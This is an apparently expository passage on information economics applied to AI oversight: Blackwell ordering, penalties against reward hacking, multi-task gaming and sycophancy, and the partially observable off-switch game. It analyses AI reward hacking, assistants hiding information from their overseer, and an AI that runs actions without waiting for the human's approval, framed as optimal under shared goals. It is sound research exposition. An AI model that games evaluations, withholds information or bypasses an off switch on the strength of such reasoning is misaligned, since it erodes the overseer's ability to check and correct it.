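An overseer who judges a whole batch of work may see how often each signal occurs, not just a single signal. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) ranks channels for a decision maker who sees these frequencies exactly, has no prior probabilities for the states, and prepares for the worst case that fits the data. For this decision maker, one channel is at least as good as another exactly when some matrix $\Gamma$ turns the first channel's table of probabilities into the second's. The entries of $\Gamma$ can be negative, whereas the entries of a garbling matrix must be probabilities, so this order ranks more pairs of channels than garbling does.

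The noisy and lenient reviews are equally good in this sense. If a share $m$ of a very large batch is sound, the noisy review passes a share $0.3 + 0.4m$ and the lenient review passes $0.55 + 0.4m$. The overseer can calculate $m$ exactly from either pass rate. Noise with a known rate does no harm if she needs only the overall share of sound work, but it still matters if she has to decide about each piece.

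The symmetric audit's blind spot remains no matter how many pieces are audited once each, because half the audits come out "low" whether a batch is all honest or an even mixture of the two kinds of misconduct. Auditing the same piece several times does help.

A similar ordering applies when the unknown state is the reward function people have in mind, which an AI has to learn from their behaviour or choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) orders data sources by which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two reward functions that look the same through it also look the same through the other. Anything computed from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source, just as a score is no better than the report it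 is computed from.

Noisy comparisons can be less ambiguous than noiseless ones in this ordering. Suppose people compare two short clips of behaviour, whose total rewards are $G_1$ and $G_2$. A noiseless judge always picks the better clip. In a common model of human error, the Boltzmann model, the judge picks the second clip with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

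where a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. With $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the better clip 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. With enough repetitions, the error rate reveals how much better one clip is, which noiseless choices never do.

This doesn't conflict with Blackwell's theorem. The errors depend on the size of the true reward difference as well as on which clip is better, so they are a state-dependent distortion of the noiseless choice rather than a garbling of it. If the judge reversed a fixed share of choices at random, the errors would reveal nothing new. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage depends on the exact form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to match.

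Whether ambiguity about the reward matters depends on what the AI will use the reward for. Noiseless comparisons may show that a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C without showing whether the person would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C. They may therefore be insufficient for choosing the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Most of the other data sources studied are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where people supplied the data.

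If two sources are incomparable, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, which makes data from several environments more promising. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and demonstrations reveal only its average reward. Rewards of 1 and 1 would look the same as rewards of 0 and 2. If the first outcome has a 90% probability in a new environment, the action is worth 1 under one reward function and 0.2 under the other, and the original demonstrations can't show which is right.

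## Does a more informative channel deter reward hacking better?

A more informative channel deters reward hacking better in the simplest case, where an AI can either do honest work or hack, and the overseer can commit in advance to penalising work that fails her review. Garbling the review never makes deterrence easier in that case. The answer is less clear when the review covers only part of the task, or when the overseer can't commit to how she will use what she sees.

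The comparisons so far held the AI's behaviour fixed and measured how well the overseer could judge the result. Now the AI has its own interests and chooses its behaviour knowing how she will respond. Economists call this moral hazard, where an agent takes an action that affects a principal who can't observe it directly. For example, an insured driver may take less care because the insurer isn't watching. Here the AI is the agent, the overseer is the principal, and the state she wants to know is what the AI chose to do.

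### The size of the penalty

Suppose hacking gains the AI $g$ compared with honest work, and a failed review costs it $L$. In training, $L$ could be the reward that a failing answer misses out on. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of hacked work that fails, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of honest work that fails. Honest work then brings the AI $-fL$ on average and hacking brings $g - dL$, so hacking doesn't pay if

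$$(d - f)\,L \ge g.$$

If honest work is always sound and hacked work always faulty, the original review has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so $L$ must be at least $1.25g$. The noisy review, which reverses a quarter of the verdicts at random, has rates of 70% and 30%, so $L$ must be at least $2.5g$.

The difference $d - f$ is again Youden's index $J$. Garbling can't increase its size, so a garbled review never needs a smaller penalty than the original. If the AI gains nothing from hacking itself, only the sign of $J$ matters, as in the training model of Rad and colleagues. The penalty also has to be larger if effort and results are only loosely connected. If honest effort produces sound work 80% of the time and hacking produces it 20% of the time, the gap in failure rates shrinks to 60% of $J$, and the original review needs a penalty of about $2.1g$.

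The overseer may also care how much an honest AI loses to false alarms on average, or how much she gives out in bonuses on average if she rewards passes instead of penalising fails. The table shows both averages for four reviews from earlier, each with the smallest penalty or bonus that deters hacking. The spot check examines one piece of work in ten, and its bonus goes only to work that it has examined and passed.

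| Review | Hacked work fails | Honest work fails | Penalty needed | Average penalty on honest work | Average bonus to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | $1.25g$ | $0.125g$ | $1.125g$ |
| Noisy | 70% | 30% | $2.5g$ | $0.75g$ | $1.75g$ |
| Lenient | 45% | 5% | $2.5g$ | $0.125g$ | $2.375g$ |
| Spot check | 10% | 0% | $10g$ | 0 | $g$ |

The noisy and lenient reviews need the same penalty $L$, but the lenient review has the lower average penalty and the noisy review has the lower average bonus. This is because the average penalty depends only on the likelihood ratio of a fail, and the average bonus only on that of a pass. The spot check was worth only 0.05 for deciding what to accept, but it has the lowest averages in both columns here. However, it requires a large $L$. If the overseer can't impose a penalty above $2g$, only the original review deters hacking.

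Deterrence also requires the overseer to penalise an AI that she knows hasn't hacked, which Blackwell's overseer never has to do. If the penalty works, the AI never hacks, so every fail is a false alarm. But if she didn't penalise fails, the threat wouldn't deter the AI.

When there are several ways to hack, an informative channel can still fail to deter hacking. In Liu's symmetric audit, the two kinds of misconduct shift the signal in opposite directions. Penalising "high" deters one kind but makes the other more attractive, and penalising "low" does the reverse, so no penalty, however large, deters both. The lopsided audit, which was better for deciding when to intervene, has the same problem. Repeating the symmetric audit solves this problem, because two audits of the same work give matching signals for 50% of honest work and 68% of either kind of misconduct. Penalising matches therefore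 deters both kinds if $L$ is at least about $5.6g$.

### The informativeness principle

The classic result on what a principal should observe comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. An agent's hidden effort $a$ affects an output $x$, and both parties may also see another signal $y$. Let $f(x, y; a)$ be the probability density of seeing $x$ and $y$ together, and $f_a$ its rate of change as effort rises. The best payment rule $s(x,y)$ satisfies

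$$\frac{G'(x - s)}{U'(s)} = \lambda + \mu\, \frac{f_a(x,y;a)}{f(x,y;a)},$$

where $G$ and $U$ are the principal's and agent's utilities from money and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants. Without the last term, the formula would simply share risk efficiently. The last term raises pay after results that point to more effort and lowers it after results that point to less.

The signal $y$ is worth including in the contract exactly when the density can't be split into two factors,

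$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\, h(x; a),$$

with effort appearing only in the factor for $x$. If it can, anyone who has $x$ could simulate $y$ without knowing the effort, so seeing both is a garbling of seeing $x$ alone. In every other case $y$ helps, however noisy it is. A very small bonus tied to $y$ adds almost no risk for the agent but still improves incentives. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman looks after some of a machine's components but not others. The owner does better by finding out which kind of component failed and paying more if the repairman had no control over it.

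The principle assumes, among other things, that the agent dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because such an agent can take on all the risk of the outcome. An AI that maximises its average reward is risk-neutral about reward, so monitoring it better is valuable mainly because penalties and bonuses have limits.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) point out in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that Holmstrom also assumes the "first-order approach" is valid. This approach checks only that the agent can't gain by changing its effort slightly. Reward hacking is often a large change, such as inventing a summary instead of reading the article. A payment rule that discourages slightly careless reading may do nothing to discourage inventing the summary.

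### Ranking channels by the cost of incentives

Holmstrom's principle compares having a signal with not having it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart extended the comparison in 1983 by showing that garbling a channel never lowers the cost of giving an agent incentives. As in the proof of the first half of Blackwell's theorem, an overseer who sees the original signal $x$ can garble it herself and pay according to the result. Each action then brings the AI the same distribution of payments as it would under the garbled channel, so the AI makes the same choice. If the AI dislikes risk, the overseer can save money by replacing the random payment after each $x$ with a certain payment that the AI values equally, which is smaller than the random payment's average.

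This argument requires that the AI's attitude to risk doesn't depend on its action. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, cites an example by Frøystein Gjesdal in which an agent's attitude to risk does depend on its action, and adding pure noise to the payments lowers the cost.

In 1982, Holmstrom called it an open question whether only Blackwell dominance guarantees cheaper incentives. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, showed that a weaker condition is enough. The condition uses $f_a/f$, the term that determined pay in Holmstrom's formula, which has a value for each signal and averages zero at the intended level of effort. One channel is at least as efficient as another if its values are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that they have the same average but are more dispersed.

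With only two actions, the corresponding value is 1 minus the ratio of the signal's probability after hacking to its probability after honest work. The original review gives 0.89 for a pass and −8 for a fail, while the noisy review gives 0.57 and −1.33. Kim's order is then the same as Blackwell's. With more actions, it ranks more pairs of channels because it depends only on small departures from the intended effort, so it is less reassuring about hacks that are large departures. It also leaves many channels unranked. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that Kim's order can seldom compare two auditing policies, though a further assumption about the agent's utility often allows a ranking.

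Xia gives exact conditions for one channel to be better than another in three classes of moral hazard problem. A payment rule gives the agent some average utility in each state, and the agent's choice depends only on the list of these utilities. A channel is therefore better if it lets the principal produce more such lists. Which channel is better depends on which payments she can make.

| Order | How one channel's table must produce the other's | What the better channel guarantees |
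|---|---|---|
| Column space | Multiply by a table of any numbers, including negative ones | It can induce every action that the other can |
| Conic span | Multiply by a table of non-negative numbers | Incentives cost no more if the agent is risk-neutral and payments can't be negative |
| Zonotope | Weight the better channel's signals between 0 and 1 to match the sum of any group of the other's signals | Incentives cost no more whatever the agent's attitude to risk |
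| Blackwell | Multiply by a table of probabilities whose rows add up to 1 | It is at least as good in every decision |

Each order in the table implies those above it. With two states, the zonotope order is the same as Blackwell's, so Blackwell dominance is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee cheaper incentives for every kind of agent. With more states, Blackwell dominance can be stronger than necessary, because a payment is a single number and the principal needs only the combinations of signals that matter for decisions between two actions. If the better channel has no redundant signals, the conic span, zonotope and Blackwell orders agree, so Blackwell dominance is no stronger than necessary.

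The column space order uses the same condition as Rosenthal's ordering for unlimited data. Known noise often leaves this order unchanged, because a principal who can make any payment can compensate by raising the stakes. For example, the noisy review can deter everything the original can if the penalty doubles.

In an example from Xia, a worker can make a project succeed with probability $a$ at a cost of $a^2$, and the firm wants the worker to choose $a = 1$. The firm can measure success in three ways. The 70% measure is right 70% of the time, like the noisy review. The half-silent measure reveals nothing half of the time and is otherwise right 80% of the time. The graded measure always gives a verdict and labels it strong or weak. Half of the time the verdict is strong and has an 80% chance of being right, and otherwise it is weak and has a 60% chance.

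| Measure | Cost with a risk-neutral worker | Cost with a risk-averse worker |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Half-silent | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| Graded | 2.7 | 15.5 |

A risk-neutral worker cares only about the average payment, so the firm saves money by paying one large bonus after the strongest evidence of success, which favours the half-silent measure over the 70% one. If the worker's utility is the square root of the payment, motivating them with a large, rare bonus is expensive, and the 70% measure becomes the slightly cheaper of the two. The graded measure is best because it also lets the firm pay a small bonus after weak evidence.

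The column space order first appeared in work on how to get honest reports from an expert. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulator who wants to know what share of patients a drug helps. The manufacturer has estimated this share but might lie. The regulator treats one random patient, records $x = 1$ if the drug works and $x = 0$ if it doesn't, and pays the manufacturer $1 - (\mu - x)^2$ for reporting an estimate $\mu$. The average payment is highest when $\mu$ is the manufacturer's true estimate, so one patient is enough to make honest reporting the manufacturer's best choice, even though the regulator learns very little about the drug from that patient directly. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit how uncertain the manufacturer is, but no finite number is enough to elicit the median of its beliefs. A weak check can therefore be more useful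 for getting an AI to report what it knows than for judging its work directly.

### Tasks with many sides

These results assume that the overseer chooses the best payment rule for her channel. If she instead rewards the AI for whatever she can measure, a more informative channel can make the work worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that agents with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. For instance, an AI rewarded for passing tests may neglect the readability of its code.

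Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI using five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two aspects.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
- The AI's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The AI has limited effort to divide among the aspects.
- The number of aspects grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools the AI can use, since tools can interact.

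The designer values aspect $i$ with weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards the first $K$ of the $N$ aspects with weights $r_i$. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns. The AI behaves as if it were maximising $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers aspect } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

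Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the designer's goals, drives the AI's behaviour. The main proposition is that aspects the evaluation doesn't cover never get more effort than the designer would want, and normally get less, so the work is worth less overall. The proof uses the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which is $1 - \lambda$ for every uncovered aspect and higher for every covered one, so effort moves towards the covered aspects.

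Suppose the work has two equally valuable aspects and the evaluation covers only the first, with $r_1 = w_1 = 1$. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is one half and quality is the square root of effort. Without the evaluation, both weights would be one half and the AI would divide its effort equally. With it, the AI puts 80% of its effort into the covered aspect, and the work loses about 5% of its value. So in this model, adding an informative but partial evaluation does harm. The overseer could avoid the harm by setting $r_1$ to zero, unless she has to reward whatever she measures.

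Wang and Huang use the ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$ as an index of which aspects an AI will favour. If raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, their ratings give too much weight to user satisfaction, and the index predicts sycophancy. But the claim that a covered aspect gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1 is false. Lowering $r_1$ to 0.8 in the example reduces the covered aspect's index to 0.9, but that aspect still gets 76% of the effort because the other aspect's index is only 0.5.

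The paper also argues that coverage falls towards zero as an AI gets more tools. This follows from the axioms if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, each tool and each interacting pair adds one aspect of quality, and the overseer can make two checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 aspects, and she can check them all. With 100 tools there are 1,090 aspects, and she can check 18% of them. With 1,000 tools she can check 2%.

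Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking gets worse without limit doesn't follow from falling coverage. Their proof relies on the damage always rising as coverage falls, which the main proposition doesn't show. In the square-root example, suppose the evaluation still covers one aspect while the number of equally valuable aspects grows. The work loses 5.7% of its value with 3 aspects, 3.5% with 10 and 0.5% with 100, because the extra effort that goes to the covered aspect becomes a small share of the total. If the score drives the AI more strongly, with $\lambda = 0.9$, the loss rises from 23% with 2 aspects to 42% with 10, then falls back to 23% with 100. More tools could therefore make hacking worse over a realistic range, but the axioms don't guarantee it.

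The number of aspects an evaluation checks is also a poor measure of what it can do. Wang and Huang argue that one end-to-end check cannot cover everything, because a single score gives the AI only one dimension of feedback. But if that score were the designer's true objective, $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality of aspect $i$, an AI that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted. Even a garbled score can rank all policies correctly, as the blindly rewritten review did. The proposition rules out such scores by assuming that the evaluation rewards some aspects and ignores the rest. Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model more tools lowers quality where nobody checks. This is testable, but they leave the experiment to future work.

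When checks take resources, the overseer has to decide which aspects to cover. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) shows that a principal should put more resources into assessing the tasks an agent is more inclined to neglect.

### When the reward is a good opinion

The overseer may not be able to commit to a rule for rewarding the agent. For example, an AI developer might give a model more autonomy if the model's record suggests it is capable, without following a set formula. Economists study the human equivalent, called "career concerns", in which people work hard now so that employers will think well of them later.

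Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, show that garbling can then increase effort. A student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and nobody, including the student, knows which. The student's grade equals their talent, plus 1 if they work. Working costs them between 1/3 and 2/3. Employers pay a wage equal to the talent they expect the student to have.

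If employers see the grade, working raises a student's wage only when it makes talent 0 look like talent 1. This raises the expected wage by 1/3, which is less than the cost of working, so the student doesn't work. If employers instead see only whether the grade is at least 1, and they expect students to work, a student who works always passes and earns the average talent, 2. A student who doesn't work fails a third of the time, which lowers the expected wage to 4/3. Working now raises the expected wage by 2/3, which is more than it costs, so the student works.

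Blackwell's theorem assumes that whoever has the better signal can respond to it in any way, including as if she had the worse one. Employers who see the full grade can't do this. They could restore the incentive by paying the same wage to everyone who passes, but each wage has to match what they believe the student is worth, and they believe a student with a grade of 5 is worth more than one with a grade of 1.

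The example depends on the large gap between talents of 1 and 5. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that garbling a single measure of performance reduces effort if higher performance is consistently better news about both talent and effort. The effect of adding another signal depends on what it measures. In their examples, a separate test of talent weakens incentives because performance then has less influence on the employer's opinion. Information about luck strengthens incentives because it makes performance better evidence of talent. By the same logic, an independent test of an AI's ability could weaken its incentive to do well on the job, while a better estimate of how hard each job was could strengthen it.

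### Seeing actions as well as results

Showing an overseer what an agent did, as well as the outcome, can also make the agent behave worse. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who has to match an action to an unknown state, either 0 or 1, and wants the principal to think the expert is good. Both states are equally likely, as are good and bad experts, and experts don't know which type they are. A good expert's private signal is always right in state 1 but is a coin toss in state 0, while a bad expert's is a coin toss in both states.

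If the principal sees only whether the action was right, the expert does best by following the private signal. The action is then right 5/8 of the time, and seeing that it was right raises the principal's belief that the expert is good from 1/2 to 3/5.

If the principal also sees the action, following the signal is no longer the expert's best strategy. Only bad experts would choose 0 when the state is 1, so choosing 0 risks ruining the expert's reputation. Choosing 1 looks at least as good in either state, so in the best equilibrium for the principal, every expert picks the same action whatever the signal. The action is then right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing about the expert's ability.

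Seeing both the action and the result Blackwell-dominates seeing only the result, provided the expert behaves the same way in both cases. But letting the principal see the action changes the expert's behaviour, and therefore the channel, so the action no longer carries the expert's private information. An AI trained to appear trustworthy could respond similarly, by doing what a trustworthy AI would typically do even when its own evidence favoured something else.

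Prat shows that seeing the expert's action helps the principal unless one private signal is much better news about the expert than the other. In those exceptional cases the principal should promise in advance not to look at the action, but they are also the cases where the action would tell her most once the expert has followed the signal. The problem is smaller when the principal sees results more reliably, because an expert who ignores the signal is then more likely to be caught. Prat therefore expects organisations to keep decisions secret until their consequences are visible, and notes that Sweden releases working papers on a public decision only after the government has implemented it.

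### Giving manipulable data less weight

Even an overseer who can commit to a rule may do better by using her data less than the evidence seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study agents who differ in a quality $\eta$ that the designer wants to estimate, and in a gaming ability $\gamma$ that she doesn't care about. She sees a score $x$ and assigns each agent the value $\beta x + \beta_0$. Agents want high values, so they inflate their scores more when the score counts for more:

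$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ measures how easy the score is to manipulate. Bayes' rule gives the best weight for the scores she currently sees, but using that weight changes the scores. She could keep adjusting until the weight she uses is also the best one for the resulting data. Frankel and Kartik prove that this stopping point puts too much weight on the score.

In their illustration, the process settles at a weight of 0.7, while the best weight to commit to is about 0.6. Some worked numbers show where the gain comes from. Let $\eta$ and $\gamma$ be independent and normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.875, and let $m = 1$. The designer's average squared error is then

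$$(1 - \beta)^2 + 0.875\,\beta^4.$$

| Weight on the score | Best weight for the resulting data | Error from poor information | Error from underusing or overusing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 (keeps adjusting) | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.61 (commits in advance) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

If the overseer lowers the weight from 0.7 to 0.61, agents game less, so the scores become more informative about quality. She underuses these better scores, which loses part of the benefit, but her total error still falls by about 9%. Once she saw the scores, she would be tempted to raise the weight to 0.76. If agents expected this, they would game more and the benefit would disappear.

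Blackwell's assumption of a fixed channel fails here too, because the weight $\beta$ appears in the formula for the score. The designer chooses the channel and the decision rule together, and can't get the best version of both.

The case for giving the score less weight depends on agents differing in their ability to game it. If they all inflated it by the same amount, the designer could subtract the inflation and lose nothing, just as a user could correct for a predictable slant in a sycophantic answer. She also loses nothing if higher-quality agents always find it easier to raise their scores, because the scores can still reveal quality exactly. Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming produces nothing useful. If some of the effort to raise a score also improves the work, she has a reason to give the score more weight.

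## Would an AI that shares the overseer's goals ever hide information?

An AI that wants exactly what the overseer wants may still do best by hiding things from her if it knows something she doesn't and has no easier way to tell her. The experts and agents in the previous examples had a reason to mislead because they had interests of their own. In the games below, both players receive the same payoff, so conflicting interests can't explain any hiding.

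Emmons and colleagues studied this question in partially observable assistance games, where a human and an AI assistant share a goal that only the human fully knows, and each sees only part of the situation.

### Interfering actions

Under their definition, an action by the assistant interferes with observations if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal whatever she does herself. "More informative" is meant in Blackwell's sense, so the interfering action leaves her with a garbling of the signal she could have had. Without the requirement of equal effects, an assistant would count as interfering whenever it gave up a little information to do something useful.

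An assistant can interfere with a human's observations without deceiving her. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still work out what each observation means. She is less certain than she could have been, but her beliefs are still calibrated.

In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would average −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant first turns on logging, which carries no penalty, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its own failures. Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human ratings can instead reward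 an AI for hiding error messages.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything the assistant observes from her own observations. They start with an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant sometimes interferes, and replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The human can then garble the clearer signal herself and act as she did before, as in the first half of Blackwell's theorem, so the new pair earns the same shared reward.

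For this to work, the human has to apply the garbling only when the assistant would have interfered, and she can identify those moments only because she can infer what it saw. If the assistant has private information, this step fails.

### Hiding software versions

The failure matters in another of their examples. The human asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install, out of ten that exist. Some of the available versions are incompatible with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can hide versions from the list. She then picks one, and both players gain 1 if it is available and compatible.

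The best assistant hides every incompatible version, and the human picks any version she sees, which always earns 1. In the formal version of the example, all combinations with at least one usable version are equally likely, and choosing from the full list would earn only about 0.53. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant hides versions. The human doesn't need to decode anything, because she does equally well by treating the shortened list as complete.

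Hiding can also destroy information that the human needs. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number of each product. The assistant sees some or none of the second numbers and may hide products from her. The simulated human chooses partly at random, but the payoffs are easy to calculate for a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first number.

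| Products hidden | Average payoff if the assistant knows all the second numbers | Average payoff if it knows none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

An assistant that knows all the second numbers should hide the two or three products with the worst ones. If it hides four, it makes the choice for her, and her own knowledge goes unused. An assistant that knows nothing extra should hide nothing. In the simulations too, hiding more was worthwhile when the assistant had more private information.

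If the assistant can send the human everything it observes, it no longer needs to interfere with what she sees. Emmons and colleagues prove this for messages that she can read without effort and always understands. They expect hiding to remain relevant in practice because real messages take effort to read and can be misunderstood.

### From single actions to whole policies

Whether the assistant has interfered with the list of versions depends on whether we judge a single action or the whole policy. The action "hide versions 3 and 7" interferes, because anyone with the full list could delete those two entries, which makes the shortened list a garbling of the full one.

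Under the policy "hide every incompatible version", what the AI hides depends on which versions are compatible. The human couldn't produce the shortened list from the full one, because she doesn't know which versions to delete. Like the review in which the AI turned every fail on faulty work into a pass, the shortened list is therefore a state-dependent distortion and not a garbling. If she knows the policy, she can infer that every version on the shortened list is compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she can no longer tell whether a missing version is unavailable or incompatible. Neither list dominates the other, but the shortened one is better for this decision.

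Emmons and colleagues therefore give another definition of interference, this one for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effects on the world and the reward but gave a more informative signal to a human who knows the assistant's policy. They prove that every game has a best pair of policies without this kind of interference, so it is never required.

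The proof makes the same swap as before. This time, the two signals it compares already include the assistant's use of its private knowledge, so the human can imitate the garbling without knowing what the assistant saw. There may be infinitely many policies, however, so each improvement might allow another without end. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing, from the best policies at each step, one that leaves the least entropy (Shannon's measure of uncertainty) about the state. A strictly more informative signal always leaves less entropy, so no other best policy can be more informative than the one they chose.

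A policy can pass this test even if it consists entirely of interfering actions. Suppose a display shows a random number below zero when it is cold outside and a random number above zero when it is warm. The assistant has better information about the temperature and replaces the number with its own estimate. Taken alone, the action "show 15" would make the display uninformative, because it would show 15 in any weather. But under the policy as a whole, the human learns more from the display than before.

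Conversely, an assistant can interfere by doing nothing. If it knows a door is locked, it could show the human this by visibly trying the handle. Leaving the handle alone has the same effect on the door but gives her less information, so a policy of doing so interferes.

The definitions are imperfect because they don't account for what the human already knows. If she has just seen which version of Linux a computer runs, then hiding it from her can count as interference, even though she loses nothing.

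The theorem about policies also assumes that the human follows her half of the best pair of policies, which can require odd behaviour. Suppose she has to choose between two computers of different brands, both built around ordinary processors. Later the assistant will choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics chips, and that choice matters ten times as much. The assistant doesn't know which kind she prefers, but it can find out by making one of the first two computers look like a graphics machine and watching which one she picks. She loses at most 1 now and can gain 10 later.

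The two could avoid the trick if she used her first choice as a code, picking the left-hand computer to mean "I prefer graphics machines". But people who haven't agreed on a code will pick the computer they like better. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human chooses this way, the assistant has to interfere to get the best result, even when judged over its whole policy. It no longer has to if the two can message each other. A human who makes random mistakes can give the assistant another reason to interfere, because a short summary may lead to fewer serious errors than a full manual.

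A garbled observation does not by itself show that an AI has misaligned aims. An overseer who catches her assistant hiding version 7 can't tell whether it was protecting her from an incompatible version or steering her away from a good one, since it would use the same command in both cases. To tell the difference, she would need to know which versions it hides across many lists. The theorems don't show that hiding is safe, because they assume the assistant shares her goals, which she may not be able to check.

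### Waiting for permission

An AI with private information also has to decide when to let a human stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to study this decision. The AI proposes an action and can carry it out, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or refuse. The human is rational and knows her own preferences as well as everything the AI knows, so an AI that shares her goals loses nothing by waiting.

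*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its File Deletion example, the human wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code for the job, and only it knows which of the two versions the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns the payoffs below.

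| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the code's average payoff would be −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it would be +2, so she approves. The pair's average payoff across both versions is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The human can then infer that any request is about new code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff is

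$$\frac{3 - 1 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

This is the only optimal pair of policies. The AI bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it shares the human's goals and she makes no mistakes. By waiting, the AI tells her that the code is new, which works only if it doesn't also wait when the code is old.

The result depends on each player knowing something the other doesn't. If the AI's observation is a garbling of the human's, the human can make any decision the AI could, so some best pair of strategies has the AI always wait. If the human's observation is a garbling of the AI's, some best pair has the AI never wait. Surprisingly, the AI sometimes waits less often as the human learns more.

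### More information, less waiting

More information can't reduce the shared payoff in these games if the players use the best policies available. This follows from a result in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010), which extends Blackwell's comparison to several players with the same interests. An information structure is a rule for what each player sees in each state. One structure is better than another if the highest payoff the players can reach with it is always at least as high.

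With two players, the definition of noise needs more care. Suppose the human and the AI each independently see a 1 or a 2 with equal probability. Acting gains 2 if the numbers differ and loses 1 if they match. Their best strategy is for the AI to act when it sees a 1 and otherwise wait for the human, who approves only if she sees a 1. This averages 3/4. Now suppose instead that the human learns only whether the numbers differ and the AI learns nothing. These new observations can be computed from the old pair, but the old pair can't be recovered from them, so the new structure is a garbling by the one-player definition. Yet the players now average 1, because the human can approve exactly when the numbers differ.

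The human gained because she could infer from the replacement something about what the AI had seen. Lehrer and colleagues' result excludes such cases by restricting which garblings are allowed. In the version that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* uses, the noise must alter each player's observation separately, though a shared coin toss may decide which kind of noise both receive. One information structure is at least as good as another in every game exactly when noise of this kind can turn the first into the second.

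*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* uses a variant of File Deletion to show that a higher payoff can come with less waiting. The variant has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code loses on average with either type, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is $(3 + 3)/6 = 1$.

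Suppose she now sees the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0 but approves on 1.1, because code B gains 3 there and code A loses only 2. These answers are right for code B on every version but wrong for code A on both older versions, where she turns down a gain of 1 and accepts a loss of 2. Over the three versions, waiting with code A would earn $-2 + 3 = 1$, while running it without asking earns $1 - 2 + 3 = 2$. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The average payoff rises to $(2 + 6)/6 = 4/3$, but the AI now waits half as often.

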